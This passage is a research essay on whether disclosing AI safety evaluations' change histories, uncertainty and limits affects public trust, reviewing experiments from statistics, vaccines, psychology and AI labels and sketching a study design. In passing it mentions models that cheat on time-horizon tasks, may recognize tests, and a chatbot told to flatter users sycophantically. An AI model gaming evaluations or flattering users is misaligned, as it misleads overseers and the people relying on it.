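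California's next scheduled review, the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, is due by 1 January 2027. It will recommend which models and developers the law should cover, but it won't address what developers must publish about their evaluations. New York's office gains the power to consider new publication requirements on 1 January 2027.

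## What other fields show about openness and trust

California's legislature expected disclosure to raise public trust in AI. Researchers in other fields have tested similar assumptions in experiments that showed people official statistics with and without a margin of error, vaccine information that included the drawbacks, scientists who doubted their own work, and news that many of a field's results had failed. Most of the changes in trust were small, so a common measure of size is useful.

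### The effect size d

An effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people read a statistic and rated how much they trusted it from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.52 among people who saw only the number and 3.51 among those who also read that it was uncertain. The standard deviation was about 1.35, so the standardized difference was d = (3.51 − 4.52) / 1.35, or about −0.75.

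If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a random person from the more trusting group will give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 70% of the time. The figure is 56% for a d of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, and 50% for a d of zero. The d doesn't measure whether a change in trust was deserved.

### Admitting uncertainty

That experiment was the first of four that van der Bles and colleagues ran online in Britain, with 4,249 participants in total. In one version, people read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some saw only that figure. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third group read instead that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These are the combined effects across the four experiments, compared with giving the figure alone:

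| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people behind it | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

People who saw a range trusted the number slightly less, which is reasonable if they had assumed it was exact. They trusted its producers about as much as before. The verbal statement reduced trust more, perhaps because it gives no limit on the error, so readers have to imagine one. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a precise range makes people less likely to see an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

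People were bad at judging how much uncertainty there was. In the second experiment, the widest range was four times as wide as the narrowest, but people who saw it did not find the unemployment figure significantly more uncertain. Trust did not fall steadily as the range widened either. Most readers don't know what margin of error is normal for unemployment, and they know even less about AI evaluations. METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 might therefore get much the same reaction as one of 11 to 13 hours. An evaluator could help by explaining what the width means, for example that the new model may be no better than the old one.

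The team also ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the same estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem less certain (d = 0.19) but had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. The 1,531 respondents were volunteers, nearly three-quarters of them men, and they rated the statisticians' trustworthiness highly, at an average of 5.3 out of 7.

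*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger follow-up, which surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement significantly reduced trust in the people who had produced the figure, by 0.12 points. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, used figures for current and forecast deaths. Adding a range had no significant effect on trust, even for the forecast, where the range was 371 to 1,081 deaths a day.

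None of these experiments found that admitting uncertainty raised trust, and there is some evidence that it can lower trust. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number. An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier work, reports that in one group of studies, between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

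An experiment on British economic growth figures, also cited by Kerr and colleagues, tested the closest thing to a version notice in this research. Some participants read that the estimate was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available", which had no effect on their trust in the source. This result is encouraging for evaluators who expect to revise their tests, although people accept a warning of future revisions more easily than news that last year's figure was wrong.

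These results favour printing a confidence interval over writing that a score "represents a lower bound", as OpenAI did in its card for o3. But they cover only what Kerr and colleagues call direct uncertainty, which is doubt about the number itself. The biggest doubts about a safety evaluation are usually indirect, meaning they concern the evidence behind the number: whether the testers tried hard enough, whether the model recognized the test, and whether scores on written questions reflect ability in laboratory work. A developer can't always put a range on those doubts, but it can sometimes come close, as METR did when it reported GPT-5.4's time horizon both with and without the successes that came from cheating.

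### Disclosing bad news

Admitting a margin of error is easier than admitting that a product has a drawback. During the pandemic, some researchers called for "radical transparency" about vaccines, even if it meant that fewer people would accept them. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) found that openness about negative features reduced acceptance but increased trust. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* gives the sample as more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.

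The two results are compatible because someone who learns of a real drawback has reason both to want the product less and to believe the person who volunteered the information. If researchers had measured only acceptance or only trust, their choice would have determined whether the disclosure looked like a failure or a success.

If a developer discloses that its safeguards stop four attacks in five, a hospital might reasonably decide not to use the model for patient records, yet put more faith in the next figure the developer publishes. Health authorities faced a real dilemma with vaccines because lower acceptance could lead to deaths. But if a model is unsuitable for some kinds of work, an honest system card should reduce its use for that work.

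A British trial compared whole messages about a vaccine instead of single facts. The Communication Initiative reports that 2,928 adults read one of three messages in April 2021. One was a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service's website. The balanced approach gave both risks and benefits, disclosed uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and addressed common misperceptions in advance. According to a summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, this approach did not make the message less trustworthy, and people with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

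The message in this trial was more like a system card than those in the experiments on unemployment figures, because it included indirect uncertainty about the quality of the evidence. But the trial changed several things together, so it can't show which of them won over the sceptics. It also used a fairly mild comparison, an NHS page that tries to persuade, and the benefit might be larger compared with an advertisement.

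### Correcting oneself

People who issue a correction admit that they were wrong, or may have been. To test how the public reacts, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, wrote interviews with invented German psychologists. In their second study, one psychologist looked back on an old finding and either called it definite, expressed doubts and called it preliminary, or gave no opinion on whether it held up. The 288 participants then rated him from 1 to 6.

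| Rating | Called the finding definite | Gave no opinion | Expressed doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

Participants rated the psychologist who insisted that the finding was definite lower on every row than the one who gave no opinion, with a d of roughly 0.65. Expressing doubts made no significant difference. The first study had seemed to show that self-criticism improved ratings of integrity, but it had compared the self-critical researcher only with one who claimed that his study had "no weaknesses". The second study, which added a neutral version, suggests that most of that apparent benefit was a penalty for overconfidence. The self-critical psychologist scored 0.21 points higher on integrity than the one who gave no opinion, a d of about 0.3. With fewer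 than a hundred people per group, the study could have missed a real benefit of that size.

This result should reassure a developer who fears that publishing a correction will damage trust, but it gives the developer little incentive to publish one. Readers can't hold a mistake against a company if they never learn of it, and in this experiment staying silent worked about as well as disclosing the error. The stronger reason to publish a correction is that people are relying on a wrong number. Staying silent is also risky if someone else may find the mistake, but Altenmüller and colleagues did not test what happens when a concealed error is discovered.

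The effect of admitting a mistake may depend on the type of mistake. Altenmüller and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Hendriks and colleagues (2016), in which a science blogger admitted an error in a post. Readers rated the blogger as less expert but as having more integrity and benevolence. The blogger had overgeneralized a study's results, which might have looked careless. In the first of the 2021 studies, by contrast, the psychologist attributed his doubts to better knowledge of methods. By the same reasoning, METR's new version of its time-horizon test should do less harm to its reputation for competence than its mistake in the curve-fitting code. xAI's admission that it had accidentally tested only English prompts might do more harm, though all three were worth publishing.

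Promises of reform had a clearer effect. In another part of the second study, a psychologist discussed reforms such as sharing data openly. The credibility of his future research was rated 4.31 if he promised to adopt them, 3.76 if he was undecided and 3.46 if he refused. In the first study, promising "some" reforms worked as well as promising "many".

That finding should worry anyone who wants trust to depend on evidence. Participants never found out whether the psychologist had kept his promise, and they gave a small promise as much credit as a large one. An AI company could get the same benefit by announcing a commitment to transparency and then publishing very little. Readers need a dated record to check whether a company kept its promise.

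The samples were also unusual. Participants came from mailing lists and social networks, and in the second study 81% were women and 64% were students. In the first study, Altenmüller and colleagues excluded 105 of the 521 people who finished because they had misunderstood whether the psychologist criticized himself or planned reforms. The results therefore describe people who understood the point of the interview.

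### When a whole field's results fail

In the 2010s, psychologists repeated many well-known experiments and often failed to get the original results. Wingen and colleagues (2020) told some people that only 39 of 100 studies had held up when repeated, and told others that 83% had. The first group trusted psychological scientists much less.

This loss of trust was also a sign of calibration, since people trusted the field less when its record was worse. In the experiment on unemployment ranges, people barely responded to a fourfold difference in width. The two replication rates were probably easier to interpret, because 39 out of 100 is clearly a poor score for research that is supposed to be repeatable. A developer could similarly report how many of its published results an outside evaluator had reproduced. Altenmüller and colleagues cite research in which successful replications increased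 the public's trust in science, so a good figure might also increase trust in the developer.

Trust was harder to repair. According to Altenmüller and colleagues, Wingen and colleagues found that neither greater transparency, such as open data, nor an explanation of why the replication failures happened changed trust in psychology. In Anvari and Lakens (2018), people trusted the field less after learning of proposed reforms.

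Altenmüller and colleagues report three possible explanations for that backlash. People may have been unpleasantly surprised that the reforms weren't already normal practice. The news of replication failures may have caused the backlash, since the text about reforms opened with it while the other texts opened with the history of psychology. Or people may have thought the reforms were too weak. The first explanation applies easily to AI. If developers announced together that they would start naming the exact snapshot they had tested, many people would learn for the first time that eight out of nine hadn't been doing so.

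Oddly, a promise of reform helped one psychologist, while news of reform hurt psychology as a whole. The comparison group may explain part of this, because the psychologist was compared with versions of himself who were undecided or refused. A person can also stand out as better than the field, while a field that announces reforms draws attention to its own problems. If the same holds for AI, a developer that corrects a benchmark may gain a little trust for itself and lower trust in every other company that cited it. If the benchmark was faulty, those companies deserve to lose trust, but the prospect of losing it gives them a reason to prefer that nobody examines the benchmark.

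### Governments that publish more

Political scientists have studied transparency for longer and in more real institutions. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 436 effect sizes from 49 studies of transparency and trust in government. The average effect was positive, at 0.13, which is small whether it is a d or a correlation (equivalent to a d of about 0.26). The effect was weaker when governments opened up their decision-making and when they published information through computers.

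System cards and changelogs are published online and explain decisions about which models to release, so they fall on the less favourable side of both comparisons. The average also combines studies of very different activities, and their findings conflict. Villeneuve, Heide and Mugellini (2025), in *Understanding Transparency Failures*, review research on the costs and adverse effects of government transparency, and note that some critics blame over-enthusiastic promises about transparency on an overly simple idea of it.

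Some of the disagreement may come from differences between readers. *Transparency and Trust in Government*, an online experiment, grouped people by how much they knew about the subject and how inclined they were to trust government. Among those who knew little, high transparency made the government seem more benevolent to people inclined to distrust it, but made no difference to people who already trusted it. Low transparency made the government seem less competent to both groups. Most people know little about AI evaluations, so the results for people with little knowledge are more relevant here.

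### O'Neill's objection

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that most campaigns for transparency misunderstand what trust requires. In her view, people should aim to trust with good judgement rather than to trust more, and for that they need both information and a way of assessing it. Publishing more provides only the information, and "a flood of unsorted information and misinformation" can leave people more confused than before.

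O'Neill thinks deception is the real threat to trust, and that secrecy is often harmless. Patients can trust a doctor who keeps secrets, and family members rarely show each other their bank statements. Transparency ends secrecy but doesn't necessarily reduce deception. It may even encourage deception, because people who know the public will read their words have a reason to be evasive. O'Neill's example is a head teacher who writes a bland reference. A lawyer who removes every specific claim from a compulsory safety report does much the same.

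O'Neill argues that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and check it. By that standard, a short changelog entry can be more useful than a long system card. "Version 1.1 removed 15 tasks" has an author and a date, and someone with access to both versions can check whether it is true. Few members of the public will do so, and most would have to rely on an auditor or a journalist. O'Neill accepts this, and wants institutions to account for themselves to independent judges who have the time and experience to assess the evidence. She acknowledges that relying on an expert already involves trust. Her argument therefore supports outside evaluators more than longer disclosures, and the public would still have to decide which evaluators to believe.

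O'Neill's argument from falling trust is weaker. She observes that reported trust fell as transparency expanded, and takes this as a sign that transparency hadn't helped. But many other things changed in those years, and trust might have fallen further without the added transparency. She also argues at length that polls are poor evidence of how much people really trust, so it is awkward for her to rely on them here. She would reply that the reformers promised more public trust, so she is judging them by their own standard. The small positive average in the later meta-analysis is also some evidence against her pessimism.

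The experiments on uncertainty don't refute her, because participants read one clear sentence, while her complaint is about hundreds of pages. A fair test would give one group a bare safety claim, another the same claim with a short note of its limits, and a third a full system card, and then measure how well each group could tell a well-supported claim from a weak one.

O'Neill's doubts about polls also apply to nearly all the experiments in this section, which measured trust by asking people to rate it. She points out that people who say they distrust the water company still drink tap water. People's choices are better evidence of trust than their answers when they have alternatives, but neither reveals much when they don't. Someone who distrusts an AI company can switch to another chatbot, but a worker whose employer has chosen the software often can't.

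### Companies that sell what they test

None of these experiments involved a source with as direct a commercial interest as an AI developer, which earns more when people believe its models are safe. A statistics office, for example, doesn't earn more when people believe its unemployment figure. This difference could change the results in either direction. Readers have good reason to discount a company's favourable test results, and equally good reason to believe it when it publishes something that could reduce its sales. But suspicious readers may assume that the company is hiding something worse.

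The trade-off that Petersen and colleagues found is also harder for a company to accept. A health authority can tolerate lower demand for a vaccine now in exchange for being believed in the next emergency. A company would lose revenue immediately, while the trust might come later or benefit the whole industry. A developer might reasonably conclude from those results that disclosing bad news would help the public but hurt its own short-term earnings, so good experimental results alone are unlikely to lead to much voluntary disclosure.

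AI companies also start from very little trust, but the evidence on low starting trust gives some reason for hope. In the British vaccine trial, the people who found the balanced message more trustworthy were those with neutral or negative views. In the government experiment, it was people inclined to distrust who came to see the government as more benevolent. Van der Bles and colleagues also studied a contested subject, asking 1,050 people to read about immigration figures. Those hostile to immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants less than others did, but reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way.

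However, these people had doubts about a vaccine, a government or immigration, and doubts about a company may work differently. Someone who thinks a developer is lying has no more reason to believe its confidence interval than its headline score. An outside check might persuade that person more than any wording the company could choose.

In nearly all of these experiments, people saw a message only once. Anyone following xAI's honesty test would have seen it change three times within five months. They might come to think the company is careful because it keeps improving its tests, or unreliable because it keeps changing its numbers, and single-message experiments don't show which is more likely.

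Participants were also shown the message, whereas hardly anyone opens a changelog. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) considered whether people value being able to look at government records more than what the records contain. They proposed this as one explanation for the mixed results of earlier experiments. If this were true of AI, a developer could gain trust from a changelog that nobody read, even if the entries were poor.

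## What experiments on AI show, and how to test the question directly

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment testing how people's trust changes when they see an AI safety evaluation's update history, the reasons for retiring it or the limits of its results. It is therefore unknown whether a changelog would raise trust in an AI developer. Researchers have tested related measures, such as certificates, warning labels and explanations of a model's weaknesses.

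### Telling people about a model's weaknesses

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, came closest, though they disclosed the limits of a model, not of a test. They asked 418 people in the UK to rate predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot.

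People who were warned about this weakness gave the predictions an average trust rating of 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples. Honesty about the weakness may not explain the difference, because the warned group had also seen examples. People who saw one example of each without the warning gave an average rating of 71, and the remaining gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

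The experiment had about 84 people in each group, so it could have missed a real effect of 4 or 5 points in either direction. Its result should mildly reassure a developer who fears that admitting a weakness will reduce trust, but it is not evidence that admitting one increases trust.

### Certificates and seals

A certificate sums up an audit for people who will never read it. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults how far they would trust AI in imagined situations, then introduced a "Digital Trust Label" and asked again. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust rose by 9.1 points where the stakes were high, as in medical diagnosis, and by 6.6 where they were low, as in music recommendations. Both are a d of about 0.3. (The paper gives effect sizes of up to 0.51, because it divides by the spread of people's changes, which is smaller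 than the spread of their ratings.)

The same people gave both ratings, and no control group rated the AI twice without seeing a label. Between the two ratings, participants also said whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Most (71%) said yes, and some of them may have raised their second rating to be consistent with that answer.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, but trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. If that holds for safety evaluations, an auditor's reputation may affect public trust more than the audit's content does, and an excellent audit by a little-known auditor could fail to raise trust.

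*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) measured what people said separately from what they did. The study asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. The adviser was a human or one of three versions of an AI called FinBot. One version had no assurance, and another had a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars. The third had undergone formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program always behaves in a specified way.

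| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Average invested | Median invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Among the AI advisers, stated trust fell slightly and the amount invested rose as the assurance got stronger, but neither change was statistically significant. The paper's full title asks whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", but the data aren't enough to tell. The difference in investment between the verified and unassured versions was about €4,300, an effect size (d) of roughly 0.14. With groups of 130, a study can reliably detect only a d of about 0.35 or more, and detecting 0.14 would take around 800 people per group. The money was also imaginary, so participants risked no real loss.

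In this experiment, people who saw the certificate also read that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and the text about the proof had a similar caveat. These caveats make the experiment more relevant to system cards than most research on seals. But no group saw the certificate without its caveat, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The certificate may have raised trust and the caveat lowered it by about as much, or people may have ignored both.

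Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested graded labels, whereas most certificates are either present or absent. The study showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels. Better grades raised trust, the intention to use the product and the price people thought it was worth. People rated products with no label about the same as those with a middling grade. If people treat safety evaluations the same way, a developer with a poor evaluation has good reason not to disclose it, because they would rate its product about the same as one with a middling evaluation.

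A traffic light gives people the answer, though, whereas they have to interpret the evidence in a changelog. Praise from the developer doesn't seem to be a substitute either. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Calling the AI "trustworthy" made it seem more benevolent and easier to use but did not significantly change people's judgements of specific driving scenarios.

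### Warnings, opinions and behaviour

Chatbots often flatter their users by agreeing with them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had instructions to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one of three:

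- that the chatbot was AI and not human
- that it might agree with them even when they were wrong
- the same warning, with a further sentence on the harm this does to relationships and well-being

The first banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals (d = 0.16 to 0.18) and in its performance (d = 0.11). They did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence, and may give "a false sense of protection".

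That conclusion is better supported for willingness to make amends than for people's belief that they were in the right. The strongest warning changed willingness to make amends by d = −0.01, and the confidence interval rules out an improvement larger than 0.09. But the warning lowered that belief by 0.09, nearly as much as it lowered trust in the chatbot's performance. Only one of these last two effects is statistically significant, which is weak evidence that they differ.

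All the participants talked to the same flattering chatbot, so lower trust was the right response. The experiment can't show whether people would have distrusted a frank chatbot just as much after reading the same warning. A developer that publishes the limits of a good test has to worry that readers might likewise distrust the test more than they should.

Other disclaimers may have little effect on trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated paragraphs of AI advice with various disclaimers. Trust was generally high whatever the disclaimer, averaging 3.94 out of 5, although participants said the disclaimers had influenced them moderately.

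*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) measured behaviour as well as opinions. Forty people read news articles that carried a detailed notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or none. Only the detailed notice reduced trust and subscriptions, but both notices made readers check the sources more. A short notice that makes people check a safety claim more without trusting it less would be close to ideal, though 40 readers is a small sample.

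These readers learned that AI had helped write the news, and many people think less of a publisher for using AI at all. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organizations were trusted less when they disclosed their use of AI. Disclosing a change to a safety test is quite different from disclosing the use of AI, so these results are a poor guide to how people would react to it.

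### News about AI

Some people will learn about evaluations from the news. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, gave 1,491 American adults short texts about recent advances in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI advances and half about other scientific advances. People trusted the AI advances less than the other advances, by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

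The experiment can't show whether news about AI lowers trust, because everyone in it read some news. The texts also differed in subject. On dating, for example, one group read about romantic chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love, and people might distrust a chatbot romance for reasons unrelated to their trust in AI research. The gaps between groups are mostly far larger than the effects of the warnings above, so a study of disclosure has to keep the subject the same in every group.

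A study also has to include both good and bad cases. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports an experiment with 433 people in which labeling posts as AI-generated lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones. Averaging across all the posts could have made the labels look harmless.

### Why before-and-after polls can't settle it

Comparing polls taken before and after developers start publishing more would be cheaper, but it would be hard to tell whether the publishing caused any change in trust. In Gallup's polls, trust in businesses' use of AI fell between 2025 and 2026, and California's disclosure law took effect in between, but much else happened in AI over those months. There is also no unaffected group to compare against, because someone in Texas can read the same system cards as someone in California.

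The effect would also be too small to detect in national polls. If 2% of adults read a system card, and reading it made them 10 percentage points more likely to trust the developer, the share of all adults who trust the developer would rise by 0.2 points. The change between two polls of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 4 points.

Even a perfect poll would measure only average trust, and not whether that trust was calibrated.

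### The missing study

A direct test would randomly assign people to read one of three things about an evaluation that is either sound or poor.

| What people read | Sound evaluation | Poor evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The bare safety claim | Starting level of trust | Starting level of trust |
| The claim with its change history and limits | Trust should rise | Trust should stay level or fall |
| The claim with an independent audit | Trust should rise | Trust should stay level or fall |

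The cases should be real evaluations whose later history is known, with the developers' names removed. OpenAI's virology result for o3 and o1 would be a good example of a poor evaluation, because a harder format later revealed a difference between the two models. A panel of specialists who don't know the aim of the study should decide which evaluations count as sound.

Some of the sound evaluations must have embarrassing histories, and some of the poor ones must have clean histories. METR, for example, found a mistake in its own statistics and published the correction. If every sound evaluation had a clean history, the study would only measure whether people dislike bad news. The histories should also be equally long, so that participants can't use length as a clue to quality.

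The audit should state what the auditor checked and found, and who paid. It will probably help readers tell sound tests from poor ones better than the version history does, because readers only have to accept a verdict. The study would measure how much better. Researchers could also randomly assign whether the auditor is a government institute, a nonprofit or a firm hired by the developer, which would directly test the result of Wischnewski and colleagues.

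One more pair of groups would be worth the money. They would read a changelog in the same format, but the only reason given in each entry would be "improved methodology". If trust rose as much as with the real history, people would be responding to the appearance of openness, and developers could earn the same trust with a changelog that explained nothing.

### How many people it needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. To compare the averages of two groups, the number of people needed in each is

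n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The squared term is about 7.85, so detecting a d of 0.1 takes 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group.

The main question is harder to answer because it requires comparing two differences. Researchers have to measure how much the history changes trust in the sound case and in the poor case, then subtract one from the other. This involves four averages, each with its own random error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4 and each of the four groups needs about 3,140 people.

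| Effect to detect (d) | People per group, two groups | People per group, difference between sound and poor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.15 | 698 | 1,396 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 785 |
| 0.30 | 175 | 349 |

The formula matches current practice, since Ibrahim and colleagues planned for 700 people per group to detect a d of 0.15. Many survey experiments are smaller. For *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a study of AI and the economy, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned 250 people per main group, enough to detect a d of about 0.25. Most effects of disclosure on trust so far have been smaller than that.

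Designing the study to detect a difference of 0.1 may be too cautious. If the history raised trust in sound tests by 0.1 and lowered it in poor ones by 0.1, the difference would be 0.2, and 785 people per group would be enough. But the larger sample would also make a negative result useful. If the estimated difference were zero, its 95% interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.07, and developers could stop expecting a changelog to have much effect on trust.

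The six groups in the design would need 18,840 people in total. Ibrahim and colleagues left about 7% of the people they recruited out of their analysis, so researchers would need to recruit around 20,200. At the $12 an hour that study paid, paying them for a ten-minute survey would cost about $40,000, which is very little for an AI company.

Researchers could run a smaller version of this experiment by inventing a sound history and a poor history for the same claim. Everyone shown the claim without a history would read the same words, so the study would need only one such group. Researchers could also compare the two histories directly, using five groups of 1,570 people, or 7,850 in all.

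Invented cases have no real outcome to check people's judgements against, however, so this is better as a first step than as a replacement.

Recruiting more people doesn't make up for using too few cases. In the skin-cancer experiment, the set of 15 predictions a person saw explained about 6% of the variation in trust, slightly more than what the person had learned beforehand did. Using ten sound and ten poor evaluations, assigned at random, would make one odd example less likely to determine the result.

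### Measuring more than a trust rating

Participants in the skin-cancer experiment rated trust, trustworthiness and accuracy separately, but the three ratings were very closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93). A long questionnaire about kinds of trust would therefore probably add little. It would be more useful to ask people how likely the claim is to hold up when an outsider repeats the test, and to pay them for accurate forecasts.

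Researchers can score such a forecast by squaring its distance from what happened, counting 1 if the claim held up and 0 if it didn't. Suppose half the claims hold up. People who see only the claims and say 60% every time have an average error of (0.4² + 0.6²)/2, or 0.26, which is slightly worse than always saying 50%. If people who see the history say 75% for the sound tests and 35% for the poor ones, their error falls to 0.09. Unlike an average trust rating, this score improves only when people's trust better matches the evidence.

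Measuring trust through behaviour requires real stakes. To test trust in a claim that an AI agent resists prompt injection, researchers could give each participant £5 and ask how much to leave in an account that the agent manages while researchers attack it. Participants would know that a successful attack empties the account. Few people have a personal decision to make about a claim on biological weapons, so researchers could instead let participants spend part of their payment on an outside review. Choosing the review wouldn't necessarily mean distrust, since the one-line notice in Prajod's experiment led to more checking without any loss of trust.

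Few people open a changelog, so the main study should show the history to everyone. If only 5% opened it and their trust changed by 0.5 standard deviations, the average effect across everyone would be 0.025 standard deviations, which would take about 25,000 people per group to detect. A smaller study could offer the history as a link and record who clicks.

### Several updates over several months

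A single reading can't show what happens when a test keeps changing. Researchers could send the same people monthly updates on one model for four months, in four randomly assigned groups:

- the score and the test stay the same
- the score changes, and a full changelog entry explains that the test did too
- the score changes in the same way with no explanation
- the score changes with no explanation, and in the third month a news story reveals that the developer had altered the test

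Comparing the second group with the fourth would show what a developer gains by disclosing a change before someone else finds it. Comparing the second group with the first would show whether frequent corrections reduce trust even when the developer explains each one.

In the last month, half of each group should learn that the model had failed in use. Tausch and colleagues told people at the end of their experiment that the adviser had either made or lost money, and trust differed by d = 1.25 between the two outcomes, although the text also attributed the result to the market. No disclosure has had an effect close to that size. They also tested whether a failure reduced trust more when the adviser was certified or verified, but the result was unclear. If an honest statement of limits reduces the trust lost after a failure, developers would have a much better reason to publish one than a small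 rise in trust on the first day.

People drop out of long studies. If a tenth leave each month, 73% remain at the end, so each group has to start with about 4,300 people to finish with 3,140. Those who lose interest in the developer may leave first, which would make the group look more trusting than it is.

### Journalists and experts

Scharowski and colleagues point out that AI documentation serves practitioners and regulators, and that most people have neither the access nor the expertise to use it. Disclosure would mostly reach the public through journalists, so a realistic study needs two stages. In the first, journalists would write a short news item based on a system card, which would describe either a sound or a poor evaluation and either include or omit its change history and limits. In the second, members of the public would read the items and make their forecasts.

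The first stage would be informative even without the second. Researchers could count how many of the journalists' items mention the main limit, how many compare scores from the same version, and how many report a change in the test as a change in AI. One hundred journalists per group would be enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.4, and asking each journalist for several items would help.

The second stage needs more readers than the formula gives, because people who read the same article will react alike. If 60 people read each article and 2% of the variation in their answers comes from the article, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + 59 × 0.02, or about 2.2, from 3,140 people per group to about 6,800.

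There is little evidence on specialists. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people, most of whom worked with AI. They saw the same model described in a simple label, a model card, a research paper and other formats. They liked the label because it was easy to understand. Their trust depended most on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was, and they disagreed about whether developers should certify themselves. Interviews like these can reveal people's reasons but can't show whether a format helps anyone reach the right conclusion.

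An experiment with specialists would be the cheapest part of the programme and should come first. Fifty evaluators could each judge all 20 cases, seeing 10 as bare claims and 10 with the history and limits, and forecast which results would hold up. If the added information didn't help these specialists, there would be little point in showing it to 20,000 members of the public. In that case, developers would need to improve what they put in the record before anyone measured its effect on trust.
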